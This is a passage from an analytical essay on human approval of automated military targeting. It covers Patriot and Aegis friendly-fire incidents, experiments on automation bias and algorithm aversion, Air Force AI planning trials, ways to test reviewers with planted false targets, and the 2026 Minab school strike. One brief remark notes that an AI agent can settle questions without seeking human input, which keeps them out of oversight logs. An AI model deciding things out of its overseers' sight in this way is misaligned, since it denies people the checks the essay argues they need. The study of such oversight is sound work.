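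The British commander who reviewed the inquiry wanted every aircraft's IFF checked after take-off and cockpit warnings added for every kind of transponder failure. The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft and more operator control, supported by new displays, software and training. The Army changed the software, added a further check on decisions to fire, and began teaching crews how to question a classification. It also tested a new command post because it no longer thought two people in a van could do the job.

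These changes solved only part of the problem. In the 2006 trials of the new software, Hawley still saw friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that cause them far too often. A decade later he wrote that training hadn't become much longer and that the Army still moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. He attributed much of the trouble to Patriot's automatic mode being nearly all-or-nothing. It gives operators few chances to influence an engagement, so with a poorly trained crew the system is in effect fully automatic.

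### How the Vincennes crew misread the data

More human control would not have been enough to save Iran Air Flight 655. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter, and the captain, Will Rogers, ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed all 290 people on board.

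The ship's Aegis system had recorded the flight accurately. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) describes how the crew still came to believe it was a descending F-14. Early in the flight, an operator picked up a military IFF signal, possibly from another aircraft on the ground, and announced an F-14. One officer suggested it might be a commercial flight. As the aircraft came closer, a petty officer repeatedly reported that it was descending and speeding up, although his own display would have shown it climbing. The officer advising Rogers on air threats relayed these reports without checking his own console.

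Rogers's decision to fire came seven minutes and five seconds after the aircraft was first detected. He had known of a possible threat for about four of those minutes, while also directing the gun battle, and he made the final decision in less than one. He had permission to fire at 20 miles but held off because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft. He fired at nine miles, after radio warnings went unanswered.

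Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, thought it probably was not, because an aircraft at that height could still have attacked.

The official explanation was "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously reject evidence that doesn't fit. *Machine Failing* puts more weight on the displays. Aegis showed altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare successive numbers during a battle. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that developed Aegis, had pushed in the 1970s for the display to show the direction of change, but lost the argument. Aegis may also have changed the airliner's track number automatically and given the old one to a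 Navy jet that was landing. Anyone who asked about the old number would then have been told that the aircraft was descending, which was true of the jet.

The two explanations are compatible, since a tired operator who expects an attack is more likely to misread a display that requires arithmetic. Crowe recommended exploring a way to show "ascending" or "descending" on the ship's large screens, and the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported plans to modify the displays and test operators psychologically. Crist also ordered a correction to guidance for ships to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Somebody had therefore decided before the airliner took off that crews should presume it hostile until they had evidence otherwise.

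In the Tornado case, the crew trusted a machine that was wrong. The Vincennes crew believed one another's mistaken reports even though the ship's sensors had the correct data. Requiring a person to approve the shot would do little to prevent either error unless that person also had an independent way to check the track and enough time to use it.

### When the veto comes too late

A human veto failed aboard USS Gettysburg, another Aegis cruiser, in December 2024. The ship was protecting the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea from missiles and drones fired by Yemen's Houthi movement. Its crew mistook two Super Hornets coming in to land for Houthi anti-ship missiles and fired at both. The crew of the first jet ejected before the missile hit it. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet.

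Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain could have intervened but gave no order to break off, hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The Gettysburg had fired both missiles within about a minute.

The people on watch didn't have the information they needed to veto a shot. They thought all the friendly aircraft had landed. The ship's IFF wasn't working properly, and The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that they didn't know this. The data link that shares aircraft positions had been failing for days. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group, so its crew had little chance to learn how the rest of the group worked. Some calls to cease fire went unheard or were ignored.

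Investigators still held the captain responsible because the information available to him, taken as a whole, didn't justify firing, and the Navy removed him. The Navy also found that the IFF software problem affected other ships, and spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. A cheaper precaution would be for Aegis to leave automatic mode, and for the crew to disregard the lack of a reply, whenever IFF is out of order. This would work only if the screen showed the fault.

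### Where the case for delegation weakens

Missile defence is the most widely accepted case for letting a weapon fire without a person approving each shot. An incoming missile carries no people, and its speed and course are good evidence of what it is about to do. The defended area is small, and the crew can see roughly what else is in it. Delay can also be deadly, because a missile that gets through can kill many people. In 1991, a Scud killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran after a software timing error kept a Patriot from intercepting it. Hawley, who criticised the Army's use of Patriot for decades, still supports a high level of automation against a saturation attack, in which missiles arrive faster than people can handle them. In such an attack, an operator who distrusts the machine and intervenes too often can be as dangerous as one who trusts it blindly.

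The Department of Defense follows this reasoning when it exempts such defensive weapons from senior review if they engage only objects. But the exemption is based on what officials intend a weapon to hit, and in 2003 nobody intended Patriot to hit aircraft.

The argument weakens when aircraft are flying in the same area as the missiles. A jet returning to a carrier flies towards the ships at about the same speed as a subsonic cruise missile, so speed and direction don't reliably distinguish the two. The calculation above gives a crew about 65 seconds for a single track at 250 metres a second, which is enough time to ask the carrier whether any aircraft are due back. A commander could also reserve automatic fire for tracks too fast to be aircraft. However, this rule might not have saved either of the aircraft that Patriot shot down in 2003. A crew chose to fire at the Tornado, and the false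 track that led to the F/A-18's loss looked like a ballistic missile.

Removing the automation doesn't solve the identification problem. Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait in March 2026 during Iranian missile and drone attacks. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed Kuwaiti air defences, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* later reported that a fighter was probably responsible. Toropin's *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (2026) reports that an American aircraft shot down an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December, after further drone and missile attacks. All seven airmen in the two incidents survived.

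Many drones are slow enough to give a person more time. A long-range attack drone flying at 50 metres a second needs more than eight minutes to cover 25 km. On the same assumptions as before, a person has over six minutes to decide about it, so its speed is no reason to fire automatically, but a large number of drones arriving together can be. Twenty would leave about 19 seconds for each, and small drones that appear only a kilometre or two away would leave much less.

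Forces have responded partly by putting more defensive aircraft in the air. Ukrainian crews fly small interceptor drones into larger attack drones, and a pilot usually watches the video and can turn away from a wrong target. On the night of the Gettysburg's mistake, the carrier group reassigned jets from strike missions to defence against drones and missiles. This added firepower but also put more friendly aircraft in front of the ship's missiles. The Gettysburg's captain had called his superiors with concerns about the change.

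Over a town, shooting at a correctly identified drone can still endanger people below. Bullets that miss fall to the ground, as does a damaged drone with its explosives, and a jammer may send a drone into a building. The Pentagon's September memo on counter-drone weapons left the rules for using them unchanged, so local commanders still have to decide where the weapons may fire. They can do much of this beforehand by marking sectors over water or empty fields where a gun may fire automatically, and requiring approval everywhere else. An operator with six minutes to spare can often let a drone pass the houses and shoot it down over the river.

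## How well people perform as approvers, and how to test it

Six minutes help only if the operator uses them to check the target. An officer who must approve an attack may study the evidence or click the button from habit, and the approval on file is the same either way. Psychologists have studied for decades how people, often pilots, use automated advice, but few have run experiments on military targeting.

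Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. It can lead an officer to approve an attack on a "launcher" that the picture clearly shows is a crane. It can also lead the officer to miss what the software doesn't flag. If the software correctly labels a launcher but gives no warning about the clinic next door, the officer may not check what is nearby. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. An officer who rejects a correct identification of a launcher may leave it free to fire at a city. Correcting one error can cause another, since an officer who has often been warned about cranes may start to mistake real launchers for them.

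Real accidents can be hard to classify. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) counts the Vincennes disaster as a case of aversion because, according to the paper, Aegis identified the airliner correctly and the crew rejected its answer. The official investigation instead describes a crew that misread accurate data. Researchers can separate these errors in an experiment because they know what the machine advised and whether it was right.

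### Experiments on following bad advice

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had 135 people play drone operators. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. They then saw one image again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot gave its opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot agreed or disagreed at random, so its opinion carried no information about the right answer.

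When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58% of the time and their decision about whether to kill 62% of the time. Their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%. A robot on a screen had as much influence as one in the room, but people who thought it intelligent followed it more often. The published figures imply that participants abandoned about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones, so they had some sense of when they had made a mistake.

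Participants had nothing left to check once the symbols disappeared. A person with only a faint memory has some reason to defer to a partner who seems competent. Holbrook and colleagues say they didn't intend to model real target identification. Their result applies best to an officer with thirty seconds to decide and no second source, and less well to an analyst who can open three other sensor feeds.

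*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used a task whose answers were easier to check, with about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. Most then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system, which the researchers described as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. Participants could then change their answer.

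People changed their answers after receiving advice 23% of the time. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Moderate familiarity therefore seems to go with the most deference. Harder rounds raised the rate by about 3.5 percentage points. People who had failed every practice round changed more than a quarter of their answers after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who had passed every one.

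These figures measure the influence of the advice, not error. The advice was right half the time, so many of the changes were corrections. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than chance, so they had little accuracy to lose by following the advice.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the answer, the cadets switched to follow wrong AI advice in an estimated 8.3% of cases (95% confidence interval 4.4–12.1%), compared with 18.2% (15.0–21.3%) for the civilians.

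The researchers suggest that military education may explain the difference but acknowledge they can't prove it. West Point selects its students, and the cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians. The civilian survey also dates from 2022, before many people had used a chatbot. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background, but comparing two existing groups can't isolate the effect of a course one of them took.

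Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make aversion much more common than automation bias. That figure is probably far too high. The 702 civilians each played five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so they should have seen AI advice about 1,560 times. The analysis covers 1,592 rounds, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with someone who was already right, and keeping a right answer isn't aversion. The study is good evidence about accepting bad advice but weak evidence about rejecting good advice. It couldn't measure what people miss when the AI gives no advice, because participants who received none had no chance to revise their answers.

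Some targeting decisions have no correct answer to score people against. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 US military cadets who had worked in command exercises for three months with either a robot assistant (41 cadets) or a human one (21). The cadets then had to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. When the assistant advised them to minimise total deaths, 48% changed their choice, with almost no difference between the robot and the human adviser. When it then advised them to protect civilians instead, 28 of the 30 who had changed their choice changed it again.

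Every cadet received advice, so some might have changed their minds simply because they were asked again. The result is still worrying for judgments of proportionality, because an officer's view of how many civilian deaths an attack justifies may depend on which consideration the software presented last.

### The Air Force's planning trials

The US Air Force has tested AI advice with working battle managers in a series of trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the first, in June 2025, average decision time fell sevenfold, according to Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools*. In the second, AI tools wrote ten attack plans in about eight seconds, while human staff wrote three in 16 minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that some of the AI plans wouldn't have worked. Their faults were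 subtle, such as a sensor unsuited to the weather, so only someone with the right expertise was likely to notice them.

The number of plans also makes them hard to check. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. In one case only 70% of recommendations were valid, though a single adjustment would have raised that above 90%. At 70%, a batch of 6,000 would contain 1,800 invalid solutions, and a person checking the whole batch in an hour would have 0.6 seconds per solution.

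The third trial, in September 2025, favoured the machines more clearly. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), the Air Force's own account, reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable. On those figures, a commander who approved the best tool's plans unread would have done better than one who relied on the staff, and a person who often overrules a good tool can make its output worse.

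That is a serious argument against adding human approval for its own sake, but it applies more to planning how to attack than to deciding whom to attack. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) also points out that the 97% came from the best of several tools, in a scenario that Air Force training doesn't usually cover. Organisers had to add the effects of weather by hand.

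The published results don't show whether the operators could pick out the bad plans. Henley quotes First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who arrived sceptical and came to trust the tools after seeing that some outputs were "about 80% solutions". Her trust was justified if she could find the missing 20%. Host's *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* (2026) says the Air Force reported faster decisions after a further trial in May 2026, while it was still analysing the results. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reports that researchers collected data on operators' workload in the latest DASH. The Air Force could learn much more with little extra work by inserting faulty plans and counting how many the operators approve.

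### What carries over to real operations

There is little evidence that an officer facing real deaths takes more care than a volunteer at a computer. In an online experiment with 52 people, *Raising the Stakes* (2025) found that higher stakes made participants follow wrong AI advice more often, though the effect was small to medium (*r* = 0.27). The stakes were far lower than in a missile strike, so the result shows only that higher stakes don't automatically make people more careful.

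Expertise helps more, but not enough. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about teaching. When the AI's label was wrong, the tutors were also wrong in 66% of cases and the public in 75.5%. The West Point result is consistent with this, although cadets have far less experience than serving targeting officers.

Laboratory studies could also understate the problem. In both aircraft studies the advice was wrong half the time, whereas a fielded system should be right far more often. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. An officer who has seen the software identify 200 launchers correctly may barely glance at the crane when the software labels it a launcher. But the officer may also have a lawyer, colleagues and live video, which the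 volunteers lacked.

Nobody should therefore use the cadets' 8.3% to predict wrong strikes. The experiments do show that people sometimes follow a machine against evidence they can see, and that the rate varies widely with the people and the task. A force has to measure its own reviewers and examine its own orders, because an officer who accepts every recommendation on instruction isn't showing a bias that training could correct.

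### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The obvious place to start is training officers on the system's failures, with cranes, decoys and launchers under netting, until they know what the software confuses. The cadets' results are encouraging, but the cadets weren't randomly assigned to training. Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that a short introduction to AI might leave people overconfident, and the Patriot crews of 2003 showed the danger of training people to trust the system. Trainees also need to learn the right answer after each case. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. An army could settle much of this by giving failure training to a random half of a class and then testing everyone on the same targets.

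Officers who form a view before they see the advice may still defer to it. Holbrook's participants gave their own answers first but reversed most of them when the robot disagreed. Those who held firm had averaged 66% confidence in their first answer, compared with 49% for those who gave in, so an early view may help mainly when good evidence supports it. The experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so it can't show whether the order made any difference. Recording the first view also lets researchers see how far the machine's assessment moved each person, and *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) uses it this way in a mission-planning task.

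A second reviewer can help a great deal if the two make different mistakes. If each catches 80% of wrong targets and their errors are independent, only 4% of wrong targets get past both. If both rely on the same four-year-old picture, the second may catch nothing that the first missed. Using separate sources therefore matters more than adding a second signature, and the second reviewer should decide before hearing the first one's verdict. But if each reviewer also rejects 5% of good targets and either can block an attack, the force loses almost 10% of them. None of the experiments above tested this arrangement, so the case for it rests on arithmetic and on accidents in which several people shared the same false belief.

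The evidence on displaying uncertainty is mixed. Cadets followed an adviser nearly twice as often when the researchers described it as thoroughly tested, while the description hardly affected young civilians. So trained people may use information about reliability. But the description didn't cover the particular aircraft on the screen, and an adviser with a good record was wrong just as often as the other. General warnings look weak, since Holbrook's robot told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. A label giving the age of the picture is more specific. None of these studies tested whether officers act on such a label, but it takes so little to add that a force needn't wait for proof.

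Common sense supports limiting workload, but there is little direct evidence for it. Horowitz and Kahn's participants deferred more in harder rounds, but some of those rounds completely hid a feature of the aircraft, so time pressure may not have been the cause. In *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, Maathuis and Cools (2025) propose a system that slows the flow of tasks and reduces the AI's authority when a person's workload passes a threshold. They tested it only in a computer simulation. Their workload equation also subtracts the share of work still done by hand, so handing work back to a tired officer lowers the calculated workload, which seems backwards. A simpler rule would be to measure how long a proper check takes and limit each officer's targets to match. If a check takes five minutes, one officer can do 12 an hour, and any further targets should wait or go to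 someone else.

Requiring written reasons also has more appeal than evidence behind it. Tossell and colleagues asked cadets to explain their choices after the first piece of advice. Nearly all of those who had changed their minds changed them again after the second, despite having written an explanation. The study had no comparison group that wrote nothing, so we can't tell from it whether writing had some effect. Machine-written reasons are no substitute. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), analyses from a language model didn't significantly change how much people relied on an AI's predictions about income and reoffending. The most useful requirement would be for the officer to name one piece of evidence that didn't come from the software. An officer in a hurry could paste in the same sentence every time, but an investigator could see that.

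### Why approval rates mislead

A force that adopts these remedies needs to know whether they work. The easiest figure to collect is the share of recommendations that people approve. That share alone doesn't show whether people are exercising judgment, although critics cite a high rate as proof of rubber-stamping and a commander may cite some rejections as proof of judgment.

Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. A weak reviewer catches 20 of the wrong ones and also rejects 45 good ones. Another reviewer rejects 65 targets at random without looking at the evidence. A careful reviewer catches 80 of the wrong targets and also rejects 45 good ones.

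| Reviewer | Wrong targets caught | Good targets rejected | Approval rate | Wrong targets approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20 | 45 | 93.5% | 80 | 8.6% |
| Random | about 6 | about 59 | 93.5% | about 94 | 10% |
| Careful | 80 | 45 | 87.5% | 20 | 2.3% |

The weak reviewer tries to judge each target but has the same approval rate as the random reviewer, who does not. The careful reviewer's approval rate is only six percentage points lower, but this reviewer lets through a quarter as many errors as the weak one. A headquarters that favored high approval rates would rank the careful reviewer last.

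A low approval rate is also weak evidence that someone judges targets well. If 100 of 1,000 targets are wrong, a person who rejects half at random will still approve about 50 wrong ones and reject about 450 good ones.

The approval rate also depends on how often the software is wrong. Let *q* be the share of nominations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones the reviewer catches and *r* the share of good ones the reviewer rejects. The approval rate is 1 − [*qc* + (1 − *q*)*r*], and it alone isn't enough to work out all three. Suppose engineers improve the software until only 20 of 1,000 nominations are wrong, and the careful reviewer still catches and rejects the same shares as before. That reviewer now rejects 16 wrong targets and 49 good ones, which gives an approval rate of 93.5%. The same rate can therefore come from a weak reviewer, from no review, or from a careful reviewer with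 good software.

The important measure is how often people approve wrong recommendations. *From Text to Trust* calls this over-reliance and defines it as the share of the AI's wrong decisions that the person agrees with. To measure it, testers have to know which recommendations are wrong.

### Planted targets, decision times and logs

In an exercise, the organisers can know which targets are false because they can plant them among the real ones. Even 20 planted false targets would be enough to distinguish the reviewers in the table. The weak reviewer would catch about four, the random one about one and the careful one about 16. The exercise must also include targets known to be valid, or a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

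Organisers can plant test cases such as a crane labelled "launcher", to see whether the reviewer accepts bad advice, or a real launcher beside an unmarked clinic, to see whether the reviewer notices what the software left out. They can measure how much the software contributes to a mistake by showing the crane to half the reviewers with the wrong label and to the other half with no label. If 70% approve it with the label and 30% without, the label accounts for 40 percentage points, and the other 30 come from a difficult picture or poor training.

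Proving that someone rarely fails takes much longer. A reviewer would have to catch 59 planted targets out of 59 before the force could be about 95% confident of a miss rate below 5%. If organisers plant one false target in every 100 nominations, as might happen with good software, the test takes 5,900 nominations. They can finish sooner by planting more, but reviewers who expect a trap every few minutes will pay more attention than they would in a real operations centre. Spreading the test over many exercises reduces that problem. Planted targets also can't reproduce the fear of letting a real missile reach a city, and they cover only the mistakes the organisers thought of. They don't belong in a live system, where one might reach a weapon.

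Decision times are available from real operations, and they can show that an officer didn't complete a check. If the video takes 15 seconds to load and play, an officer who approved in six didn't watch all of it. Comparing times across targets is also useful, because an officer who spends the same few seconds on a warehouse in the desert as on a building beside a school probably isn't weighing the difference.

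A long approval time is much weaker evidence of care, because the officer may have been answering a telephone. A short time may be adequate if the same officer studied the folder an hour earlier. Once officers know that headquarters tracks approval times, some will wait before clicking. Commanders should review cases with suspicious times, but should not set a minimum time as proof of judgment.

Logs can provide some of the information that decision times don't. A useful log would record the officer's initial judgment, the software's recommendation, the sources the officer opened, the age of each source and the final decision. If an officer changes 60 initial judgments in a month, each time to match the software's recommendation, someone should ask why. The software may have been right each time, and checking that requires later evidence of what the targets were. Even if a log shows that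 a picture was on the screen, it doesn't show whether the officer understood it.

Records from operations also tend to reveal wrong approvals more readily than wrong rejections. After an attack, analysts may discover that the supposed launcher was a crane. If the officer rejects a real launcher, it drives away and nobody may ever learn that the software was right. A force that learned only from these records could therefore push its reviewers towards aversion. Further surveillance of a random sample of rejected targets would help to correct this.

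The hardest cases to find are those that never reached the officer. Davidovic points out that an AI agent can decide when to seek human input, and an officer's log won't contain the questions the agent settled alone. A separate team could take a random sample of places where the software raised no warning and search them by hand for clinics, schools and parked buses. The work is slow and will usually find nothing, so a force under pressure to save staff will be tempted to drop it.

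## How the checks failed in the Minab school strike

A hand search of that kind might have found the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The school had a website, brightly painted walls and a football pitch, but the US military's target database still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful force in Iran's military and politics. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds. People had at least nine chances to prevent the strike, the first about ten years before the war.

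### Who died and who fired the missiles

American and Israeli strikes began across Iran at 9.45 that morning, and the provincial governor said the school was struck an hour later, according to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). It was a Saturday, a school day in Iran.

The most detailed death toll is the Minab prosecutor's count of 156, from early April. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, lists 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and the unborn child of a pregnant teacher. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* reports more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. In a July letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), 25 senators cite reports of at least 175 dead,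 including about 120 children. Iranian state media gave a figure of 168. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports this as the number of children killed, in addition to 14 teachers, while Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports it as the total. The prosecutor's later count suggests it was the total.

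Most of these figures come from Iranian officials. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) quoted the journalist Banafsheh Zand, who said in March that only regime sources had confirmed the figures and asked what boys were doing in a girls' school. The school taught boys and girls on separate floors. Airwars, a conflict research group, has since spent months recording the names and ages of the dead from open sources. Its *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026) puts the number of schoolchildren killed at more than 100.

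The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, but the evidence that it fired the missiles is strong. KBC's *UN experts say grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* summarises the findings of UN investigators, who point out that no other party to the war has Tomahawks. Stewart and Ali's *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* reported in March that American forces were the ones attacking southern Iran. President Trump claimed that Iran had Tomahawks too, but Sky News' *Senators demand Pentagon reveals outcome of Minab school strike probe* (2026) notes that he gave no evidence.

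The UN investigators also concluded that whoever fired the missiles meant to hit the school building. If so, the missiles worked as designed, and the mistake was in the choice of target.

### Nine chances to stop the attack

The Pentagon has confirmed very little. Hegseth announced in March that a general from outside Central Command would lead a formal investigation. Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified in May that the case was complex because the school was on an active missile base. That location would not by itself make the school a lawful target, because a building's legal status depends on how the building itself is used. The UN investigators found no sign that anyone used the school for military purposes.

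The Pentagon has not confirmed that any of the following failures contributed to the strike. Most of the account comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg, whose investigation the Los Angeles Times carried, and to CNN:

| Chance to stop the attack | Who could have taken it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The site's label as a military facility | Staff who maintained the target database | Anonymous officials |
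| New walls, entrances and a pitch, from about 2017 | Anyone who looked at recent pictures | Satellite images |
| An analyst's note in 2019 | Whoever could have passed it to the database's staff | Anonymous officials |
| Further reviews in later years | The reviewers | Press reports, which the senators repeat |
| Warnings that the data was old | Senior commanders | Anonymous sources |
| Optional vetting | The commander who could request it | Nobody has said publicly whether it took place |
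| A review by civilian-harm specialists | Commanders and Pentagon leaders | Anonymous officials |
| The compressed schedule | The leaders who set it | Anonymous officials |
| Staff's belief that Maven would flag bad data | Central Command staff and their superiors | Anonymous officials |

The original label may have been correct, since satellite pictures from 2013 show the school building and the Revolutionary Guard base in one compound. But the label went into MIDB, a database from the 1980s that still depends heavily on manual entry. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that MIDB's automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and that congressional auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old. An error like the one at Minab was therefore likely, and other records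 may have had the same fault.

The changes to the site are the best-documented part of the story because anyone can buy the satellite pictures. By 2016 a fence separated the school from the base, and the school had its own entrance. Builders seem to have finished the dividing walls by 2017. A picture from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. An internet search would also have revealed the school. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

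At least one American analyst noticed the changes to the site. In 2019, seven years before the strike, the analyst recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the target database, so the people choosing targets never saw the note. According to the senators' letter, the analyst noted that the site appeared to have become a school, while the Los Angeles Times mentions only remarks about modifications. A note about a new wall would have been easier to overlook than one about a school.

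Others looked at the site several times after that without correcting the database. According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that the pictures used for the strike were seven years old. That would date them to about 2019, when the pitch and the painted walls were already there. Albergotti argues that reviewers who couldn't compare new pictures with old ones had little reason to doubt the target. They may have needed an earlier picture to notice a new wall, but not to recognise a playground. If the date is right, the reviewers either had a poor picture or were checking something else, such as whether the building was still standing.

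Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* repeats CNN's earlier finding that, as the war approached, senior commanders bypassed alerts from the targeting system that intelligence on potential targets was severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency". Targets with expired intelligence are supposed to come off the list, so the alerts should have been enough to stop the strike. Nobody has said how many other targets carried the same alert. If hundreds did, commanders may have come to see it as a routine nuisance.

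It is also unclear whether Central Command asked the intelligence agencies to vet its targets. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting before the first day of a new campaign. Albergotti writes that human reviewers would have looked over the targets again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Both statements describe normal practice and don't establish what happened in February. The remedy is better evidence if the agencies vetted the site and missed the school, or compulsory vetting if nobody asked them.

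The civilian-harm specialists did not review the site. Their job was to map the civilian surroundings of a target, judge who was likely to be there and suggest safer ways to attack. The Biden administration had built up their teams after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. Sources told the Los Angeles Times that Hegseth's cuts reduced several teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team from ten people to one. Commanders also chose not to involve the specialists in planning. Their review had never been mandatory, but it had become routine in recent years.

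The White House wanted an overwhelming attack that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the Guard's navy was high on the target list. This left less time to finalise targets. The Maven software also made it easier to hurry, because it did in minutes much of the work of preparing a list of proposed targets, which used to take staff hours. But the senators point out that the administration had spent weeks planning the war, so its leaders could have started checking the oldest targets earlier.

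Some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials couldn't explain why. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but said that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them. Palantir's defence may be sound in a contract dispute, but it doesn't explain why nobody corrected the misunderstanding, especially when the company had staff at Central Command's headquarters to keep the software running.

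### Which explanation fits best

In March, Albergotti argued that humans were to blame and that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. He is right that the mistake began with people. The false label existed before Maven became central to American targeting, and no published account blames software for mistaking the school for a base. Software that compared the target list with public websites might well have saved the children. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but Defense One describes Claude as an interface that doesn't recommend targets directly. Neither account connects Claude to the choice of the school.

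But staff can rely too much on software even when it has made no mistake. If they take the absence of a warning as a sign that the intelligence is current, they may stop checking. The reports that this happened at Central Command came out months after Albergotti wrote. They also fit poorly with CNN's account that the system gave warnings and commanders ignored them, which would mean the commanders relied on the software too little.

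Both accounts could be true of different people. Commanders may have seen the alerts in one system, while staff working in Maven never saw them and assumed there was no problem. No published report establishes whether the alerts appeared in Maven. The answer affects the remedy, because a better display would help staff who saw no alert but would not stop commanders from overriding one unless their power to do so was also reduced.

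"Human error" is too broad to explain much, since people designed the databases, set the schedule and cut the teams. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, was more specific. He said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, but also that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism. By 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. A force with too few targeting specialists will make more mistakes even if each specialist is careful.

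The false label survived because the databases were old, but that explains only part of the failure. Everyone involved knew that such records go out of date, which is why the alerts existed. Haste is the best explanation for why the alerts were bypassed, but it can't explain the earlier failures, because reviewers had years of peacetime to correct the record.

The staff cuts plausibly contributed to the strike, though this is harder to prove. Specialists whose job was to look for civilians would have had a good chance of finding a school with its own website. But the Los Angeles Times reports that it is unclear whether their checks would have raised doubts about this site. Even a full team of ten couldn't have helped if commanders still kept it out of the planning.

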